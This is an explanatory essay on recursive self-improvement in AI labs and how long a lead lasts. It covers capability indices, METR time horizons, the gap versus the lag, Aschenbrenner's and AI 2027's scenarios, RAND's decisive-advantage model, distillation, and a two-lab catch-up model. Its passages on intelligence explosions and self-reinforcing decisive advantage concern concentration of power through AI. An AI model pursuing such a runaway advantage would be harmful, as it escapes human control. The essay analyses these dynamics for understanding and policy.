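# Self-improving AI and how long a lead over rival labs lasts

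## What self-improvement means here and how a lead is measured

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, with each generation speeding up work on the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) returns to that passage and asks what the "self" in the modern term refers to. In today's AI laboratories, one model writes code and runs tests that go into a different, later model, and the firm's staff and computers are as much a part of the process as the model is, so the laboratory is what improves itself, if anything does.

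In its full form, self-improvement needs no human direction. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and adds: "We are not there yet." Anthropic and its rivals now have AI-assisted research, in which AI writes code and runs experiments while people choose the problems and judge the results. Some writers use the term more loosely. In January 2026, Axios's *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applied it to models that keep learning after their training ends, which is different from one model helping to build the next.

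### From an idea to a released model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and only a few firms build them. Building one starts with ideas for changing the model's architecture, training data or training procedure, and people still set the direction at this stage. To check how far that is shifting, Anthropic picked out 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude at which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to the human's choice 64% of the time. This figure overstates the model's ability, since Anthropic had chosen moments where the human went wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a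 strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The next stage is experiments. A full-size training run costs too much for trying things out, so researchers test ideas on small models and keep the few that work. AI has advanced furthest at this stage. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim covers only well-defined tasks, and even so the results are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for agents, which are AI systems that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The agents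 finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

For the training run itself, the laboratory combines the methods that survived and trains on a large cluster of chips, often for months. Agents mostly monitor the run, and in OpenAI's figures they passed 79% of training-run checks. They also fix problems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag.

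The laboratory then evaluates what the new model can do and how safely it behaves. Software scores many of the tests and models grade others, but people decide which results to trust. People also decide whether to release the model; at OpenAI they "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview before outsiders could, so a laboratory's best research assistant may be a model that nobody outside has tested. Most public comparisons between laboratories use released models, so they can miss part of a lead.

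### Compute, and methods that save it

Compute means computing power. Training compute is used for the run that produces the model, and experiment compute is used for the trials beforehand. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute times all the multipliers the lab has found so far.

Suppose a lab trained its last model with 100 units of compute. Since then its researchers have found a better architecture, which halves the compute needed for the same result, and a better mix of training data, which makes training 1.5 times as efficient. If the two gains combine fully, the lab's methods are three times as efficient as before. The lab has also bought more chips and can spend 400 units on the new run. Effective compute is then 400 × 3 = 1,200 units, twelve times the old figure, with a factor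 of four from chips and a factor of three from research. AI-assisted research affects the factor of three. If it doubled efficiency once more in the same period, effective compute would be 2,400 units with no extra chips in the training run.

Finding multipliers takes both researchers, who supply ideas and code, and experiment compute, which shows which ideas work. Each input limits how useful the other can be (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). Uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output or speed, therefore differs from the factor by which the laboratory's progress rises, because a researcher who gets code ten times sooner still has to wait for the experiment to finish.

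Speed is also different from output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with much uncertainty, that AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic perhaps tenfold, so that each does ten days of work in one day. One researcher working ten times as fast achieves more than ten researchers at normal speed, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

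Returns to research, written *r*, measures how hard the search is. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here is the product of the multipliers, which was 3 in the example. If the laboratory doubled its total research effort to date, *r* would be 2 if efficiency rose from 3 to 12, and 1 if it rose only to 6.

### How a capability index works

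Effective compute describes the inputs to a model. To measure what the model can do, evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A capability index addresses this problem by merging many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

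The construction, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores on record, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

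The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the record in November 2026 at 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Many older tests barely distinguish between models at that level. By the formula above, a model at 164 should score about 98% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 about 99.8%, so a ten-point lead on the scale becomes a gap of less than two percentage points on the test, which a few faulty questions could hide. To reduce this problem, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

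Small differences on the index deserve little weight, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's lead over that model in Lee's comparison was also only two points. The lead depended on the subject, too. Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

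A bigger omission is work that no program can grade. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI cautioned that the measures showing faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so labs can train models directly against the checks. Progress elsewhere may be slower. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

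Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, which draws partly on private benchmarks, so its points are not interchangeable with Epoch's. The AECI matters because the evaluation organisation METR used it for the main public measurement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found more informative.

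### How a time horizon works

METR also maintains the other common measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

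A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models usually finish them much sooner. The model's chance of success varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved roughly a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

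Time horizon estimates are imprecise. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The method is weakest on long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. In May 2026, just as Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 16 hours, METR added a notice that measurements above that length are unreliable. Horizons measured on those tasks are therefore too unreliable to rank the stronger models released since.

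The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained with clear instructions, a program scores the result, and a newcomer could do them without knowing the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The time horizon is good for tracking the trend over several years but close to useless for deciding which of two rivals is ahead this autumn. In its note, METR makes much the same point about differences of 10% or 20%.

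### The gap and the lag

A lead can be measured in two ways, which people often confuse. The capability gap is the difference in index points between two laboratories' models on a given date. The lag is the time since the leader's models first reached the follower's current level. As an example of a lag, Mantell and Stewart's newsletter reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six to seven months earlier.

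What connects the two is the leader's recent pace. If the leader is 10 points ahead and has been gaining 20 points a year, it passed the follower's present level six months ago. If it has been gaining 40 points a year, it passed that level three months ago. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | Leader's recent pace (points a year) | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 | 10 | 6 |
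| Faster progress, same gap | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| Faster progress, wider gap | 40 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Slower progress, narrower gap | 10 | 7.5 | 9 |

In the third row, the leader is further ahead in capability than in the first, but the follower is fewer months behind. A reader who uses only one measure will conclude that the leader is pulling away if that measure is the gap, or that the follower is catching up if it is the lag.

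Neither the gap nor the lag predicts how long a lead will last. If a leader gains 40 points a year and a follower gains 20, a gap of 10 points is a lag of three months. But the follower needs six months, not three, to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader has gained another 20 points, so the gap has doubled to 20 points and the lag to six months.

### Two questions and three views

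The dispute over self-improving AI is about whether progress speeds itself up and who keeps the gain. The feedback rate is how fast a laboratory's speed of progress grows because its own models help with the research. Who keeps the gain depends largely on the catch-up rate, the share of the capability gap that a follower closes per year by learning from the leader.

One view is that the leading lab will pull away because its best models work on their successors before any rival can use them. A second is that its lead will fade within months as rivals adopt its ideas and use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A third is that bottlenecks such as experiment compute and human judgement will hold progress to a steady pace, however quickly AI writes the code.

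## The view that the leading lab will pull away

I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). According to his own note on the argument's origins, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he had worked it out in talks in 1962 and 1963. He concluded that, because each machine could design a better one, "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

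Good compared machines with people and left open what happens between two owners of such machines. Suppose two labs follow the same accelerating path, with the follower six months behind, and the pace of progress doubles every year. The capability gap then doubles every year too, but the lag stays at six months. The leader pulls away in time as well only if its head start lets it accelerate in a way its rivals cannot match. Otherwise, its lead is decisive only if the capability gap grows so large within the six months that the follower's later arrival no longer matters. Later writers have argued for both possibilities.

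### From a head start to a lasting advantage

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He meant a lead by the United States and its allies over China, if export controls keep China from getting millions of chips. He thought it unclear whether such a lead would last. He also expected several American companies to have all the chips they needed, so he was not predicting that one of them would pull away from the others.

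Another passage in the essay does apply to firms. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just come close to matching OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step. Amodei attributed this to timing, because the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behind such models was new and labs were spending so little on it that several could keep up. He wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more.

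Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a stronger case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* starts from the trend at the time, when better methods were making training about three times as efficient each year. He calculated that once AI could do a researcher's whole job, a leading lab's chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, who could make ten years of that progress in one, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. This assumes that a million times more research effort raises the pace only about tenfold, because the researchers would share the same limited compute for experiments. He allowed for a gradual start, with research speeding up 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027 and tenfold by 2028 or 2029.

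At that pace, a short lead could be decisive. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner wrote that "even months of lead on superintelligence could mean a decisive military advantage", again referring to rival countries rather than labs.

The most detailed version of this view that concerns a firm is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Its fictional leader, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 OpenBrain's internal model, Agent-1, speeds up the company's progress on methods by 50%, so one week brings as much progress as a week and a half would without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments. Methods account for about half of AI progress in the scenario and compute for the rest, so overall progress is about 25% faster at this stage. Work on methods later goes twice as fast with Agent-1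 as it would without AI, three times as fast with its successor by January 2027, and ten times as fast by the middle of that year.

In AI 2027, rivals repeatedly catch up with the models OpenBrain has released, but not with the ones it uses internally. In early 2026 several of them match its public model, one with open weights, but OpenBrain's staff are by then using something better. The authors have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do what people can do, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

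### How a lead would feed itself

For a while after a lab finishes a model, nobody else can use it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as writing in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that it had let his team bring some product plans forward by six months. However, Sottiaux was praising his own company's product, and shipping software sooner is different from doing research faster.

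Rivals can buy access to the best public model, and Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. But the model they buy may always be a generation behind the leading lab's own. Three days after Sottiaux's post, OpenAI announced that a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow. Liberty points out that this does not show that Astra helped build the stronger model.

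How much first use adds to a lead depends on how long the period of first use lasts and how far the private model is ahead of the rivals' models. Suppose a lab's unreleased model makes its research 1.5 times as fast for six months, while its rivals' own models make theirs 1.2 times as fast. In that time the lab does nine months' worth of ordinary research and each rival does 7.2, so the lead grows by 1.8 months of work. If the factors were 3 and 1.5, it would grow by nine months.

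Nobody outside the labs can easily check what these factors are. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects each frontier lab's effective workforce to grow from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of agents within a couple of years, "almost entirely behind closed doors" and just as enormous new data centres open. But it is unsure how much this would speed up progress. It imagines a lab with 1,000 researchers, 800 looking for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 looking for new methods. Agents could take over much of the work of the 800, but those researchers may already have been finding most of the worthwhile gains. If so, the yearly improvement might double, or rise by only a fifth, and it thinks a tenfold rise is unlikely. The 200 could test far more ideas, but they would still have to come up with the good ones.

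Faster research then has to produce the next model sooner, which is the step METR tried to measure at Anthropic. A full training run takes months, but Aschenbrenner argues that a lab can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten it. If methods become 100,000 times as efficient, the lab can use a factor of ten of that gain to finish its run in days. It might also save up several improvements for one very large run, in which case outsiders would see a sudden jump after a quiet period.

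A better model also brings in more money for chips, both to train its successor and to run more research agents. Amodei argues that labs spend the savings from cheaper training on making smarter models, because those models are worth so much. AI can also help labs get more computing from their hardware budget. Liberty reports that OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip, and that AI-written code for the chip ran selected parts of a model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Revenue may still fall short of spending. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute alone, so it depends on investors, who can also back a rival.

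All of this helps the leader only while its findings stay secret. Labs used to publish nearly everything, and Aschenbrenner thought this was why so many companies had fairly good models in 2024. By then the leading labs had stopped, and he expected "far more divergence ahead" between them, with a few American labs holding secrets as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much compute, or more. Quantitative trading firms show that such secrecy is possible, since they keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He thought only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

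This is also the weakest part of his argument, and he knew it. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and he expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. Keeping methods secret also doesn't stop rivals from learning from a model once it is on sale.

### Which labs could do this, and whether they should

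If the advantage comes from having the best model in-house, a lab that is well behind cannot get started. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, drew this conclusion in a post that gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick* reports. He argued that Meta and xAI had failed to keep up and that the best Chinese open-weight models trailed by several months, so recursive self-improvement, if it happens, will probably come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. His judgement depends on where the labs stood at the time. If the three leading companies' models are about equally good, they will all get a similar speed-up, and none of them will pull away from the other two.

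Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objects to labs keeping this advantage for themselves. In posts from June 2026 quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed an "easy solution" for anyone who wants to slow self-improvement: the lab with the top-ranked model agrees not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else gets access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, "by definition", not advance, and no one lab would gain too much power. He complained that Anthropic had done the opposite by using its top model for frontier research while saying that it would sabotage others who tried. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open self-improvement up to as many people as possible, but he thinks it is inconsistent for a company to call for caution while keeping the best tool to itself.

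Howard's objection assumes that sole use of the best model widens a lab's lead, so he and the people he criticises agree on the mechanism. His remedy is less reliable than he suggests, because a rival with access to the top model could use it to build a better one. The frontier would then advance with a different lab in the lead.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

How strong does the feedback have to be to outrun what rivals learn? Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model of this for the American research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, so it describes countries or blocs better than firms. It tracks the gaps between them, measured as logarithms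 of the ratio of leader to follower:

- *x*, the gap in technology, meaning how good the AI systems are
- *z*, the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses them
- *h*, the gap in hardware to run them on
- *y*, the gap in income, which follows from technology, deployment and ordinary capital

Once the initial head start has faded, the first three change each year as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

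change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if positive)

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks without influence from the other gaps. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years as the follower learns. If λx is positive, the gap grows because better AI speeds up AI development. λx is roughly the rate of this feedback minus the rate at which the follower catches up. The other parameters link the gaps. β is how much an economy learns from using AI, ρ is how far better technology widens its use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, τ reduces deployment, and *h* replaces *z* in the first equation because economies learn only from systems that are actually running.

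A lead can reinforce itself in three ways. The last column shows how many simulated leads grew in each way until the leader had a hundred times the follower's income:

| Source of the growing lead | Condition | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up AI research | λx > 0 | 1,942 |
| Income buys hardware, which allows more use and more learning | βμ > λx(λh + μ), when hardware is scarce | 80 |
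| Use improves the technology, which widens use | βρ > λx·λz, when hardware is plentiful | 2 |

Only the first needs self-improving AI. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, λx and λz are both −0.2, so advantages in technology and deployment fade quickly, and their product is 0.04. The lead still grows, because β and ρ are both 0.9 and their product is 0.81. In another case, the links are weaker and hardware is scarce, so the condition in the second row applies. Its left side is 0.01 and its right side is 0.015, so the lead stays bounded. With plentiful hardware the lead would grow, because βρ is 0.08 and λx·λz is only 0.0225.

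Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing the values at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead was the kind that fades in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% it was the kind that grows, but it was still modest after 20 years, with the leader's income about 30% higher on average. In the remaining 51% the income gap reached a hundredfold. A longer head start made these extreme outcomes more common. Where investment responds quickly, their share rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one. The share of leads that fade stayed near 20% regardless of the head start.

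These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five of every eight runs, which makes the technology gap self-reinforcing by assumption. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, about 5%, produced one.

Sytsma calculated the upper limit of 0.50 from the recent growth rate of software efficiency, 1.4 a year in logarithms. He supposed that automated research makes this growth four times as fast, which adds three times the old rate. He counted half of software progress as relevant and assumed that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after rivals imitate it. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. He chose a quarter for simplicity, but the two sides disagree about precisely how much the leader keeps. If rivals copied everything,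 the result would be zero. The calculation also supposes that only the leader has automated its research, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are both well on the way to doing so.

When the technology gap is self-reinforcing, the follower has little time to respond. Sytsma tested restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware that begin once its income is five times the follower's. The strongest package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the runs with it. He also notes that if followers learned faster the further they fell behind, a runaway gap would level off at a very large size.

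### What would have to be true

If the view is right about today's labs, the same lab should stay in front and the lag behind it should lengthen from one generation of models to the next. That requires all of the following:

- The leader's unreleased model speeds up its research clearly more than the best models its rivals can use speed up theirs.
- The faster research produces better models sooner, even though compute for experiments is limited.
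- Each improvement in research speed helps enough with the next one to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.
- The leader's feedback rate stays above its rivals' catch-up rate, which means that its most valuable methods do not leak and that rivals cannot recover them from its released models.
- Its revenue and investors let it keep adding compute at least as fast as its rivals do.

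## The view that advantages will spread and fade quickly

On this view, AI may well speed up AI research, but the speed-up will not stay with the lab that achieves it. Rivals learn from the leader's discoveries, and they have more to copy as its lead grows. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that few technologies seem to spread as fast as improvements in AI methods, and called the industry "structurally diffusive". He added that AI research depends heavily on raw intellectual power, which very capable AI would make abundant.

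*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that has run three times since 2022. A frontier lab makes an advance, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead. Other labs then work out what it did ("Nothing stays secret forever"), reproduce it and close the gap. The paper reports that, for open-weight models, each catch-up has taken half as long as the one before.

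### How gains reach rivals

The easiest thing for a rival to learn is that a result is possible. A lab with ten possible research directions, only one of which works, will on average try five or six to find it. A follower that has seen the result and can guess the direction needs to try only one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

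Followers still have to get the details right, and published papers supply some of them. Frontier labs now publish little but still read others' papers, so they also pick up ideas from smaller labs. Staff who change employers bring knowledge that the papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, said in January 2026 that he did not expect any company to have technology that no other company had. TeamDay's *State of AI 2026* quotes his reason: "Researchers are frequently changing jobs, changing labs, they rotate." He thought budgets and hardware mattered more than ideas. Moves between labs can also help the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, so they can hire talent away.

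Labs may even arrive at similar methods without learning from each other. Most of them buy chips from the same few suppliers and train largely on public data. If each lab's AI searches for the best way to use the same chips and data, the AIs should find methods that perform about equally well, even if the details differ. This convergence could take a long time, and private data makes it less likely. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that Google has its web index and YouTube, and that every provider collects conversations and corrections from its own customers, which rivals cannot easily get.

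Distillation copies abilities more directly, because the follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In the original technique, the developer knew the stronger model's design and training data, but a rival sees only the model's output. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) therefore distinguishes imitation from true distillation, and describes imitation as only "a moderate concern for companies".

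Later models gave imitators more to train on. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed the reasoning that led to its answers. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's output scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 28.9%. About four billion tokens (fragments of words) of output are enough for this kind of training, called distillation. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

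Distillation can be expected to help less in future, for two reasons. Labs now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which was the most useful part to copy. Imitation also breaks down on long tasks, as Taboga explains, because the student learns what the teacher does in situations the teacher gets into, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If the student has a probability ε of leaving the teacher's path at each step, its chance of leaving at least once in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. With ε at 1%, that is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. A follower can use reinforcement learning to teach its model to recover, but it needs its own compute and training tasks.

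When a lab releases a model's weights, rivals can study the finished model and train it further. Whether they can keep doing this depends on whether labs with good models continue to release them. Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a motive. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has been moving toward closed ones.

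Finally, a follower can use the leader's product for its research, as Meta does when it buys Claude, so part of the feedback from better models reaches the leader's rivals. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both closed labs with strong internal feedback and little exchange, and networks in which spillovers distribute the feedback among several labs. A leader can prevent this, and make distillation harder, by keeping its best model to itself or choosing who can buy it.

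Epoch AI doubts that all these channels can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even a follower that knew exactly how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced their own research. But this doubt applies less to the largest American labs. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was buying about as much compute as the biggest companies in the field, so a rival of that size needs to copy the leader's ideas but doesn't also have to overcome a chip shortage.

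### A model of two labs

A simple model illustrates how learning from the leader competes with feedback, though it is not meant as an estimate. Let *a*_L and *a*_F be the leader's and the follower's capability in index points, *g* the speed of progress at a starting level *a*_0, *f* the feedback rate, and *s* the catch-up rate.

leader's speed = g + f(a_L − a_0)

follower's speed = g + f(a_F − a_0) + s(a_L − a_F)

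Each lab speeds up as its own model improves, and the follower also learns from the leader in proportion to the gap. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap:

change in gap = (f − s) × gap

If *f* is 0.69 a year, the leader's speed doubles every year. If *s* is 2 a year, learning alone would close about 15% of the gap in a month. With both rates in effect, the gap shrinks at a rate of 2 − 0.69 = 1.31 a year, so it halves in 0.69/1.31 years, or about 6.4 months.

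Unlike the gap, a small lag shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on feedback. The lag is roughly the gap divided by the leader's speed. The gap changes at the rate *f* − *s* and the leader's speed grows at the rate *f*, so the lag changes at the rate (*f* − *s*) − *f* = −*s*. Feedback cancels out because it increases the gap and the leader's speed by the same proportion. With *s* at 2, the lag halves in about 4.2 months.

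The table shows the position after one year if the leader starts out improving by 20 points a year, the gap is 5 points, the lag is 3.3 months, and *f* is 0.69. The lag is slightly more than 5/20 of a year, or 3 months, because the leader was improving more slowly when it covered those 5 points.

| Catch-up rate *s* (per year) | Gap after one year (points) | Lag after one year (months) |
|---|---|---|
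| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.69 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.3 |

At a catch-up rate of 0.3, which is below *f*, the gap widens while the lag shrinks. With no learning, the lag stays constant, as in the earlier example of two labs on the same accelerating path.

In the model, a follower that does its research with the leader's best AI, and gets it as soon as the leader does, has the same speed-up as the leader, so the gap shrinks at rate *s* whatever *f* is. If the product on sale is halfway between the two labs' own AIs, half the feedback cancels and the gap changes at rate *f*/2 − *s*. A leader that sells its best AI early therefore gives up much of the advantage of having built it.

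*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same catch-up term for two countries. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to reach a leader that stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. To fit those figures, the follower must close about 10.6% of the gap each month, or *s* ≈ 1.3 a year, and get 81% of its initial progress from learning. These numbers are derived from the scenario, not measured. At that catch-up rate, the leader's speed would have to grow about 3.6-fold every year for the gap between two equal labs to widen.

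### Unequal compute, secrecy and breakthroughs

The two labs in the model are equally good at research, but real labs differ in compute. Gan shows that, without feedback, the gap moves towards the difference in the labs' research speeds, divided by *s*. If the leader gains 20 points a year, the follower's own research brings only 10, and *s* is 2, the gap approaches 10/2 = 5 points, and the follower stays about three months behind.

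Feedback makes unequal compute matter more. Suppose that at any given capability the follower's own research is a fraction *p* as fast as the leader's would be. The gap divided by the leader's speed then settles at

(1 − p) / (s + f(1 − p))

With *p* at one half, *f* at 0.69 and *s* at 2, this is 0.21 years, which corresponds to a lag of about 2.8 months. The lag then stays constant, but the gap in points doubles every year because the leader's speed does. A catch-up rate above the feedback rate is therefore not enough to close the gap if the follower has much less compute.

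The model also assumes that the follower learns from the leader's latest work. If the follower learns only from released models, and the leader keeps each one private for six months, learning cannot bring the lag below six months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay in a model of competing firms, where a longer delay lets one firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Leaks and departing staff shorten the delay, but outsiders cannot see how long it is. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI came close to the frontier with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Anthropic released a stronger model a few days later. Some commentators suspected that American labs keep finished models in reserve, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

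Research progress also comes in jumps. Suppose the leader alone makes a breakthrough worth 10 points once a year. Even if the gap halves every 6.4 months in between, it never closes, and it eventually swings between about 3.7 points just before each breakthrough and 13.7 just after. But the next breakthrough may come from another lab. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI began the era of reasoning models, but Anthropic began the era of agents, although it had never led on the earlier era's benchmarks.

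For a lead to fade within months, then, several conditions have to hold:

- The catch-up rate is high. To halve the lag in six months, *s* must be about 1.4 a year, and to halve the gap in six months it must exceed *f* by about 1.4.
- The follower has enough compute for its own research to keep pace.
- The leader releases its best models soon after finishing them, or its methods leak quickly.
- Breakthroughs take less time to copy than to make, or different labs take turns making them.
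- Customers can switch easily, so that a technical advantage does not outlive itself as a commercial one.

The last condition holds at least partly. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), several business leaders said their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so they can switch providers.

### Who keeps the value

If several labs have nearly identical models, they may earn little even if their customers gain a great deal. A lab has already paid for training by the time it sells access to a model, so it gains from any sale priced above the cost of running the model. If it charges more than that cost, a rival with an equally good model can charge slightly less and take its customers. The labs keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the running cost, which leaves little to pay for training. Self-improving AI could speed this up if it leads every lab to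 similar models and equally efficient software for running them. Most of the gain from artificial general intelligence would then go to customers and to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chips, energy or private data, rather than to the companies that built it.

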